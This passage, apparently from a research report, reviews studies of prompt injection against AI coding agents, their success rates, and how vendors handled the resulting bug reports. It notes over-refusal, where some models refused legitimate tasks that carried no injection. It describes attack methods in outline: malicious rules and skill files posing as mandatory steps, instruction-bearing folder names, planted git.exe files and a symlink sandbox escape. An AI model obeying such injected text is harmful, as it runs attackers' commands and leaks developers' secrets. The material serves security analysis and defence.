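The paper defines one of its main figures, the 83.4% success rate on a TypeScript project, in two inconsistent ways. Its text says that 89% of the payloads led Cursor to run commands and that 83.4% "of these executions" were successful attacks. But its breakdown of outcomes lists 83.4% successful attacks, 12.1% runs with no commands and 4.5% runs with only harmless commands. These add up to 100%, so 83.4% must be a share of all 314 payloads.

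| Interpretation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all payloads, which fits the breakdown | 262 ÷ 314 | 83.4% |
| Share of the payloads that led to any command | 262 ÷ 276 | 94.9% |
| Share of all payloads if the paper's text were right | 230 ÷ 314 | 73.2% |

AIShellJack could also count an attack as successful when the agent's command matched only a fifth of the expected one, and sometimes less. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the software 99.1% of the time. However, only 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share also held for the TypeScript project, about 75% of the payloads there would have done everything the attacker wanted.

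Success varied by type of attack. The table gives the average attack success rate against Cursor over the five projects for six of the eleven categories. Some payloads belong to more than one category.

| Category | What the attacker wants | Payloads | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | To get into the system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery | To learn about the machine and its files | 56 | 91.1% |
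| Credential access | To obtain passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion | To avoid detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence | To keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | To send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

The top and bottom rows are based on very few payloads. Discovery includes requests that a legitimate project might also make, such as listing the environment variables. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of payloads, and a test with more data theft and less discovery would probably have produced a lower rate.

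The same model had different attack success rates in different products. Attacks on the TypeScript project succeeded 69.1% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 41.1% in Copilot, while the paper gives both 76.8% and 73.9% for Cursor. Gemini was therefore more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot.

Small changes to the injected text had a large effect. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the standard wording, which labelled the attacker's task a mandatory first step, worked 15 times. Two versions without that label worked only once in total. Changing the developer's request mattered much less, as the injection worked 15 to 19 times with each of the five versions. These rates don't describe injected text in general, though an attacker would choose wording that works.

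Liu and colleagues also argue that turning off automatic commands wouldn't stop these attacks. They told Cursor to put the attacker's command in a program file instead, and 277 of 314 attempts produced a file with malicious code that would run when a developer ran the program. This supports their argument only in part, because they didn't measure how many developers would run the file without reading it.

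All these figures are for 2025 versions of the software, Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102. The products and the models have changed greatly since then, so 84% is a poor estimate of how often the same attacks would work in December 2026.

### Malicious skill files

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They tested Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, at Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers use both.

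The researchers took 471 Linux attack commands from Atomic Red Team. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Unlike the AIShellJack payloads, these files contained the command itself, presented as a "preflight" step that the agent had to run before doing anything else. The user asked the agent to build a simple web app, but also told it to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask. The harness approved every action, and each run was limited to two minutes.

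The paper reports that attackers' skills "exploited" Gemini CLI in 95.5–96.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 71.6–74.0%. The lower figure in each range is based on the majority verdict of three small judge models. The higher figure adds runs in which the agent clearly promised to run the command but two judges missed it.

A run counted as a success if the agent announced that it would run the command, whether or not it did. The researchers also searched the shell logs and transcripts for evidence that the command had run, and found it in one of 5,629 completed runs. Counting only confirmed executions would have given a success rate of about 0.02%.

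Yang and colleagues blame the time limit and a restrictive sandbox for cutting agents off before the command could finish. That may be right, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing ran. But it is hard to reconcile with their reason for choosing the two-minute limit, which was that it gave agents enough time in early runs to run or decline the command. The study is good evidence that the agents were willing to follow malicious skills, but "exploited" is too strong for what it measured. Its description of the rates as a lower bound on the risk is doubtful for the same reason.

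Even the agents' intentions were hard to score. One judge model classified Qwen Code as having agreed to run the command in 94.8% of runs, and another in 22.4%. Qwen Code often mentioned the preflight step and then moved on to the web app, which left its intention unclear. One researcher then labelled a sample by hand without seeing the judges' votes, which gave an estimate of 70.9% for Qwen Code, close to the judges' majority verdict.

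The agents explicitly recognised a skill as unsafe in only 112 runs, or 1.99%. Most of the other failed attacks failed because the agent ignored the injected step or never committed to it. Qwen Code sometimes declined the step because it had nothing to do with building a web app, which protected the agent without any judgement about security. Qwen Code agreed in 38.5% of the data theft runs, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

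The results cover only one task and one style of attack. Gemini CLI ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model, so its results may not apply to Google's stronger models.

### Newer tests of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition, counting an attack as successful only if a planted secret reached a test server. The researchers, a different group from the one behind HarnessSecurity-Bench, added malicious code to configuration and test files in 20 real projects. They then gave Codex 0.130.0 (with GPT-5.4) permission to do anything and ran it 1,920 times.

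The success rate depended heavily on what the user had asked for:

| Task | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Agents tended to inspect configuration files before installing a project, but to run test files rather than inspect them. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings without clearly reducing successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Very short requests made attacks slightly less successful. In the example the researchers examined, the agent did less work and never reached the malicious test.

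These attacks planted code as well as instructions, so a developer who ran the poisoned tests by hand would also have exposed the secret. The study measures how agents handle hostile projects, a broader problem than prompt injection. Zhu and colleagues also tested other combinations and found that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) compared ordinary injected text with text in a rules file. The table shows how often each attack worked and, in the last column, how often the agent still completed the user's task during the ordinary attacks.

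| Agent | Ordinary injection | Rules file | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 36.7% |

The rules-file figures come from 30 cases, so they correspond to 19 successes against Codex and four against Claude Code. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be about 45% to 78% for Codex and 5% to 30% for Claude Code. These ranges don't overlap, so Codex was very probably more vulnerable to malicious rules files. But Claude Code completed far fewer of the user's tasks, and an agent that does little is harder to hijack, so attack success rates are hard to interpret without also measuring how much useful work the agent does.

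Some injections alter the code an agent writes instead of making it run a command. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested rules files that steer agents towards made-up software packages, such as "numpy_hl" in place of numpy. An attacker could publish malware under the invented name for someone to install. By the more lenient of the study's two measures, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of tasks against Cursor and in 31% to 59% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had refined the injected text on a different agent, so an attacker wouldn't need to test it on the target product first.

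Requiring approval for commands does little to stop this attack at first, because the agent is only writing code. An unfamiliar package name also looks far less alarming than a command that uploads a password file.

### Hidden text from real GitHub pages

Researchers wrote the attacks in all these tests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) instead collected text hidden on GitHub and aimed at AI agents, then replayed it on models current in November 2026.

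Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. These refusals stopped both the attack and the legitimate task. Six of Opus's refusals and four of Sonnet's continued after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible content seems to have triggered those. In another 24 runs, Sonnet completed the task and pointed out the injection, which is the best outcome for the user.

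In other runs, a model contacted the attacker's server and printed its environment variables during one attack from the Codex repository, and the model applied the labels the attacker wanted in four attacks on agents that sort issues. According to the study, small, fast models are the most exposed, and these are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Deployed agents may also use older models than those tested.

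Removing hidden comments before the model receives the page would have stopped these attacks completely. It would also remove legitimate hidden instructions and wouldn't help against injections in visible text.

### Where "over 85%" comes from

People discussing coding agents often claim that prompt injection succeeds more than 85% of the time. The figure comes from the January 2026 review by Maloyan and Namiot, who summarised 78 earlier studies and ran no attacks themselves. Their review contains two different claims that use this figure.

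One claim is that adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and keep adjusting their attack until it gets through, succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences. The supporting figures come from six systems that try to detect injected text, none of which is a coding agent. Attackers got past them at rates of 93%, 91%, 89%, 85%, 82% and 78%, so only three of the six exceed 85%. The figures are still useful because the systems' developers had reported rates of at most 12%. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may do little against someone who can try new ones.

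The second claim, that more than 85% of attacks compromise at least one major platform, comes from MCPSecBench, a benchmark of 17 types of attack on MCP. If researchers tried ten attacks on five products and each attack worked on exactly one product, the rate by this measure would be 100%, because every attack compromised at least one product, even though only 20% of the attempts succeeded.

Neither figure measures the chance that a planted instruction will hijack a particular coding agent. The review also misreports AIShellJack's results, giving data exfiltration as the most successful category, at 84%, and persistence as the least successful, at 41%. In the original results, exfiltration had the lowest average success rate of any category, and 41% and 84% are the lowest and highest rates across different projects, products and models.

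### Results for individual models

Model developers publish their own injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

The number of attempts makes a large difference to what 0.41% means. If it is the chance per attempt, and the same in every scenario, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time:

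1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

If it is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more robust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version of the model on 9 November, so the figure isn't the latest for Fable either.

The success rate of injection depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A coding agent that can also control a browser or desktop may therefore be much easier to attack than tests in a coding environment alone suggest.

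Gray Swan supplies some of the outside tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, had the lowest success rate so far on one of the firm's benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how one such test works:

1. Gray Swan collects recordings of real agents at work, including coding agents, and finds a point where an outsider could have inserted text.
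2. An attacking model called Shade writes an injection for that point.
3. The model under test continues from there.
4. The attack succeeds if the model achieves the attacker's goal in its next turn.

Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, which could make Claude look weaker than its rivals. According to the report, readers should therefore be cautious when comparing different models.

### How low and high rates can both be correct

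A model that almost never follows injected text in the tests reported in its system card can still power a product with a high attack success rate, mainly because the text appears in different places. Gray Swan's test puts it in content that the model should treat as information, whereas AIShellJack used rules files and Yang and colleagues used skills, both of which agents are supposed to obey. In *AutoRedClaw*, moving the attack into a rules file raised the success rate against Codex from 23.3% to 63.3% with the same model.

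Some attacks also succeed without the model reading anything malicious. In a closer analysis of runs where the user had asked for the tests, Zhu and colleagues found that agents read the poisoned file 72.3% of the time, and that the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those cases. Together, these account for this share of all the runs:

0.723 × 0.513 ≈ 0.371, or 37.1%

But the total success rate was 44.7%. The remaining 7.6 percentage points, about one success in six, came from runs in which the agent never read the file but ran tests that executed the attacker's code. Better training against injected text can't prevent that, or flaws such as GitSpawn, in which the harness starts the attacker's program on its own.

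The high rates also tend to come from tests of older or smaller models, with approvals off and looser definitions of success. These conditions don't make the rates wrong, but they limit which systems the rates describe. A model's low attack success rate is useful for comparing it with other models in similar tests, but it is weak evidence for the safety of a product that loads strangers' rules files and runs their code without a sandbox. AIShellJack's 84% is likewise a poor estimate for a current model reading a web page under close restrictions.

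The table compares the main tests. Its results shouldn't be ranked against one another, because the attacks and definitions differ.

| Study | Products and versions | Attacker's access | Permission mode | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, September 2025 | Cursor 1.2.2; Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Rules file | All commands approved automatically | The agent ran a command that at least partly matched the attacker's | 66.9–84.1% for Cursor's automatic mode; 41.1–52.2% for Copilot |
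| Yang and colleagues, August 2026 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash; Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus | Skill file | All actions approved automatically | The agent said it would run the command, or ran it | 95.5–96.1% for Gemini CLI; 71.6–74.0% for Qwen Code |
| Zhu and colleagues, August 2026 | Codex 0.130.0 with GPT-5.4 | Any file in the project, including code | Full autonomy | A secret reached the test server | 8.6–45.5%, depending on the task |
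| *AutoRedClaw*, October 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.4; Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rules file | Automated test with no person approving actions | The agent carried out the attacker's action | 63.3% for Codex; 13.3% for Claude Code |
| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5; Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Content reached through a browser connection | Automated review of actions | An action that would have caused irreversible harm | 0% for Claude Code; 5.83% for Codex |
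| Fable 5 system card, reported by Digital Applied, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, tested as a model | Injected text in coding scenarios | Model test, not a test of a product's approval settings | An adaptive attack succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

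## What large audits found and how vendors responded

Most of the researchers cited so far examined one product or looked for one kind of mistake, but a few teams have audited many coding agents at once. Because these teams sent similar reports to competing companies, their results also show how differently those companies respond.

### Bad Vibes

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman presented their audit, *Bad Vibes*, at Black Hat Asia 2026. The title mentions 70 attacks, but they had sent vendors more than 81 reports before they stopped counting. They concentrated on what an attacker could do once injected text controlled the model, so their counts measure weaknesses in harnesses rather than how easily the models are fooled.

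| Type of flaw | Products affected | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (running a command that should need approval) | 16 | 26 | 7 |
| File access (writing to a protected file or outside the project) | 15 | 43 | 9 |
| Sandbox escape | 5 | 13 | 1 |

These totals add up to 82 reports and 17 CVEs, while the talk's summary gives "81+" and 18. The individual entries for file access add up to 42, which would make the total 81 reports. The extra CVE is unexplained, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

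The same mistakes recurred across products. For example, most agents mishandled symlinks to files that didn't exist yet, a mistake that caused one of the two DuneSlide flaws in Cursor.

A flaw in Claude Code's sandbox let one command remove the write limits on the next. The sandbox made a new list of writable folders for each command, and the list included a temporary folder. A sandboxed command could replace that folder with a symlink to the root of the file system. Before the next command, the sandbox followed the symlink and added the entire disk to the list.

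Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor paid the researchers about $50,000 in total. The audit's tables list 48 reports for those companies' products, which works out to roughly $1,000 per report. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say most of the big vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs.

### Mindgard's audit

In March 2026, Piotr Ryciak of Mindgard presented a second large audit. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) names Codex, Kiro (Amazon's AI code editor), Antigravity and Cursor among the affected products, and says that vendors had fixed some of the flaws and were working on others. According to Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, the audit found 37 vulnerabilities in more than 15 tools, and Mindgard sorted the vulnerabilities into 25 recurring patterns. Enyioha helps develop OpenCode, one of the affected agents.

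One of the flaws was in Gemini CLI, where a project could specify a command for finding its available tools. Gemini CLI ran this command before asking the user whether to trust the folder, and declining did not stop the program that had already started.

In an attack on Kiro that needed no malicious settings, the attacker used a folder's name to tell the agent to read a file inside the folder and follow the instructions there. Kiro read the name while indexing the project, then read an API key and sent it out in a URL. The attack worked whether or not the user had trusted the project.

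Mindgard also found that once a Claude Code user had trusted a project, the project could change in nine ways without Claude Code prompting the user again. According to Enyioha, some vendors assigned CVEs to flaws of this kind, while others classed the same pattern as informational.

*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) covers more than two dozen vulnerabilities from Johann Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs in August 2025, and Marzouk's IDEsaster research covers more than 30. Both researchers seem to have found the Copilot setting that turns off approval prompts, so the counts probably overlap, and their sum shouldn't be read as the number of distinct flaws.

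### Why CVE counts are a poor measure of safety

The *Bad Vibes* tables also list results by product. Combining the three types of flaw gives these totals for some of the best-known agents:

| Product | Reports | CVEs, including unpublished ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 3 | 2 |
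| Cline | 2 | 2 |

The researchers reported five times as many flaws in Codex as in Cline, but a buyer who compared only CVEs would conclude that Codex was safer. Buyers can't reliably rank the products by the number of reported flaws either, because the researchers may have spent more time on some than on others.

Ten of the 17 CVEs in the tables were also still reserved, meaning they had identifiers but no published records. A user searching public databases at the time of the talk would have found at most seven.

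CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and large vendors often do this for their own products. A vendor that doesn't consider a flaw a vulnerability has little reason to assign one, though another authority can. Mindgard published Cursor's git.exe flaw on 14 July 2026, and the security company VulnCheck reserved an identifier for it the next day. VulnCheck published the record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), on 17 July, seven months after Mindgard had first told Cursor about the flaw. The record lists only the version that Mindgard tested, so a scanner that relies on it could miss other vulnerable versions.

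CVEs also don't correspond one-to-one with mistakes. One CVE covers all eight of RyotaK's bypasses of Claude Code's command checks, whereas in IDEsaster a single editor feature could produce a separate CVE for each product.

Vendors fix some vulnerabilities without public notice. In July 2026, Manifold, the firm behind GitSpawn, reported that a repository's setup command could run in Cursor before the user had answered the trust prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a new build on 23 July made the command run only after the prompt. Six days later, Cursor closed the report as informative and published no advisory.

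Cursor generally discloses vulnerabilities, and The Hacker News counted 33 published Cursor advisories in July 2026. A count that high partly reflects a company's willingness to publish. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman conclude that an agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities, and their figures for Codex and Kiro support this.

### One flaw, four verdicts

Cymulate's reports about planted git.exe files offer an unusually direct comparison, because four companies judged nearly the same behaviour. The Hacker News describes their answers:

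- GitHub accepted the report on Copilot CLI and paid a bounty, then downgraded the flaw to low severity.
- Google agreed that the Gemini CLI report was valid but had released no fix by 4 June 2026.
- OpenAI closed the report on the Codex desktop app as "Not Applicable", because an attacker who can replace git.exe already has access to the system.
- Cursor closed the report on its command-line tool as informative, because findings that require a malicious program "lack an attack vector".

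OpenAI's reason doesn't fit the attack, because the attacker puts a file in a repository and doesn't need to replace the real Git program or have prior access to the victim's machine. Cursor's reason is little better, since downloading a repository is an ordinary way for a stranger's file to reach a developer's disk.

Software companies have treated this mistake as a vulnerability before. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that stores Git passwords, received a CVE and a fix because it ran a git.exe file from the repository being downloaded.

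### What vendors' rules cover

Bug bounty rules determine which reports earn a reward and give some indication of what a company considers its responsibility. The table combines written rules with decisions on individual reports.

| Company | Accepts as a vulnerability | Treats as a known risk or the user's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Project code that runs before the user accepts the trust prompt | The project's configuration once the user has accepted |
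| OpenAI | Injected text that makes an agent cause harm in at least half of attempts | A git.exe file planted in a project |
| Google | Valid flaws that it doesn't already know about | Known issues, which in 2025 included injection attacks on Antigravity |
| GitHub | Injection that exposes another repository's data or skips a required confirmation | Injection that only changes Copilot's output |
| Microsoft | Ways around VS Code's confirmation for sensitive edits | A page in a trusted project that reads files elsewhere on the disk |
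| Cursor | Sandbox escapes | Attacks that need malicious content in a repository, prompt or MCP server |

Anthropic says in its May 2026 bounty rules that it is working on a broader fix for commands that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. Until then, it will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. A broader fix makes sense after so many individual ones, but closing reports this way gives researchers less reason to look for bypasses that the fix might not cover. Under the same rules, users are responsible if they let Claude Code edit files automatically and another program then executes one of those files.

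OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection in a separate safety programme if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold excludes flukes that staff can't reproduce, but also attacks that would be worthwhile for a criminal. If ten developers' agents read an injection that works 10% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of hijacking at least one of them, assuming the attempts are independent.

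An injection that works unreliably can still count as a vulnerability if it exposes a flaw in the harness. OpenAI fixed the `git show` flaw in Codex even though the model often refused the injected instruction. OpenAI's staff may also move reports between the safety and security programmes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues that the company already knows about. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google's list of known issues for Antigravity included data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Antigravity is based on code from Windsurf, and Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that flaws he had reported to Windsurf that May were still present.

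GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* allows rewards for prompt injection with a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another repository. In a blog post on its bounty programme, however, GitHub holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool. CamoLeak fits both descriptions, because the victim asked Copilot about a stranger's pull request and Copilot leaked private code. The criteria in *Ineligible submissions* are the better rule, since they depend on what the attack achieves.

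AWS and Google responded differently to similar flaws. In AWS's Kiro, a prompt-injected agent could write a task file that ran automatically when someone opened the folder. AWS assigned the flaw CVE-2026-10591 and fixed it in version 0.11. Google downgraded Pillar's report of a very similar attack on its Antigravity IDE.

### The case for each side

Vendors' best argument is that developers use coding agents to run code, and no harness can make it safe to run a stranger's program with full privileges. A company has to limit what it counts as a vulnerability, and a user's decision to trust a project is a natural place to set that limit. GitHub adds that strict rules leave staff more time for serious flaws. AI tools have helped people submit many more reports, including many with no demonstrated impact, and some bounty programmes have closed because of the volume.

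Researchers mainly object that users can't take responsibility for a decision the software never shows them. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) argues that people open repositories to inspect them and don't expect this to run anything. It also points out that Cursor's Workspace Trust was off by default and that its restricted mode disabled the AI features people use Cursor for.

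The vendors have a good case when the user saw an accurate description of what would run and agreed to it, but a weak one when code runs before any approval prompt, as with git.exe, or when the prompt names the wrong file, as in GhostApproval.

Automated pipelines are a harder case for Anthropic's rule. Adversa AI found that Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs unattended, and that Anthropic's official GitHub action turns on a project's MCP servers automatically. If a team runs the action on a stranger's pull request, the stranger's server can start without anyone trusting the project first. The team chose to run the action there, but that is a much less specific decision than accepting a trust prompt.

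Mindgard also argues that a company can refuse to pay for a report and still fix the flaw. Cursor eventually did so. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) called the git.exe flaw out of scope in July, but an August update said Cursor now finds Git on its own and rejects any copy in the open folder. The update told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

### How long fixes took

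The seven disclosures in the table aren't a representative sample, because researchers have more reason to publish a detailed timeline when a vendor has handled a report badly.

| Flaw | Reported | First known response | Fix | CVE | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: leak through name lookups | 26 May 2025 | Accepted | By 6 June 2025 | Yes | None known |
| Copilot: approval prompts turned off | 29 June 2025 | Reproduced | 12 August 2025 | Yes | **Bypassed**, then fixed again |
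| Cursor: CurXecute | 7 July 2025 | Patch merged on 8 July | Version 1.3.9, according to NVD | Yes | **Bypassed** using capital letters, then fixed in 1.7 |
| Cursor: planted git.exe | 15 December 2025 | Reply on 15 January 2026 | Confirmed in August 2026 | Yes, from VulnCheck | None known |
| Codex: `git show` | 7 January 2026 | Not reproduced at first | 4 February 2026 | None by July 2026 | None known |
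| Cursor: DuneSlide | 19 February 2026 | Rejected on 23 February | 2 April 2026 | Yes, two | None known |
| Claude Code: TrustFall | April 2026 | Declined | None announced in response | No | Documentation now describes a separate prompt for MCP servers |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI released their fixes within 11 to 44 days. Cursor merged a patch for CurXecute in one day but took about eight months to confirm a fix for git.exe. Its first reply to Mindgard about the git.exe flaw took a month because an automated invitation to its bounty programme had failed. Cursor then closed the report as out of scope, and HackerOne, which runs the programme, reopened it after reproducing the flaw.

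Cursor was acting on other researchers' reports at the time. On 13 February 2026, it published an advisory for the nested-repository flaw, which another firm, Novee, had reported. Three days later, Mindgard asked about its own report and received no reply.

A fix released quickly may not last. The table lists two bypasses, and later versions of Claude Code also undid two of Anthropic's fixes, the clearer trust prompt and the block on running a project's Git command at start-up.

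Adversa AI argues that Anthropic has repeatedly fixed individual settings without reviewing the practice of letting projects supply them. It counts three such patches between October 2025 and March 2026, each for a different setting that a malicious project could exploit. Adversa recommends that Claude Code ignore every project setting that expands what can run without approval, and accept those settings only from the user or an administrator. Each developer would have to approve shared tools once, but Anthropic would no longer have to wait for researchers to find the next dangerous setting.
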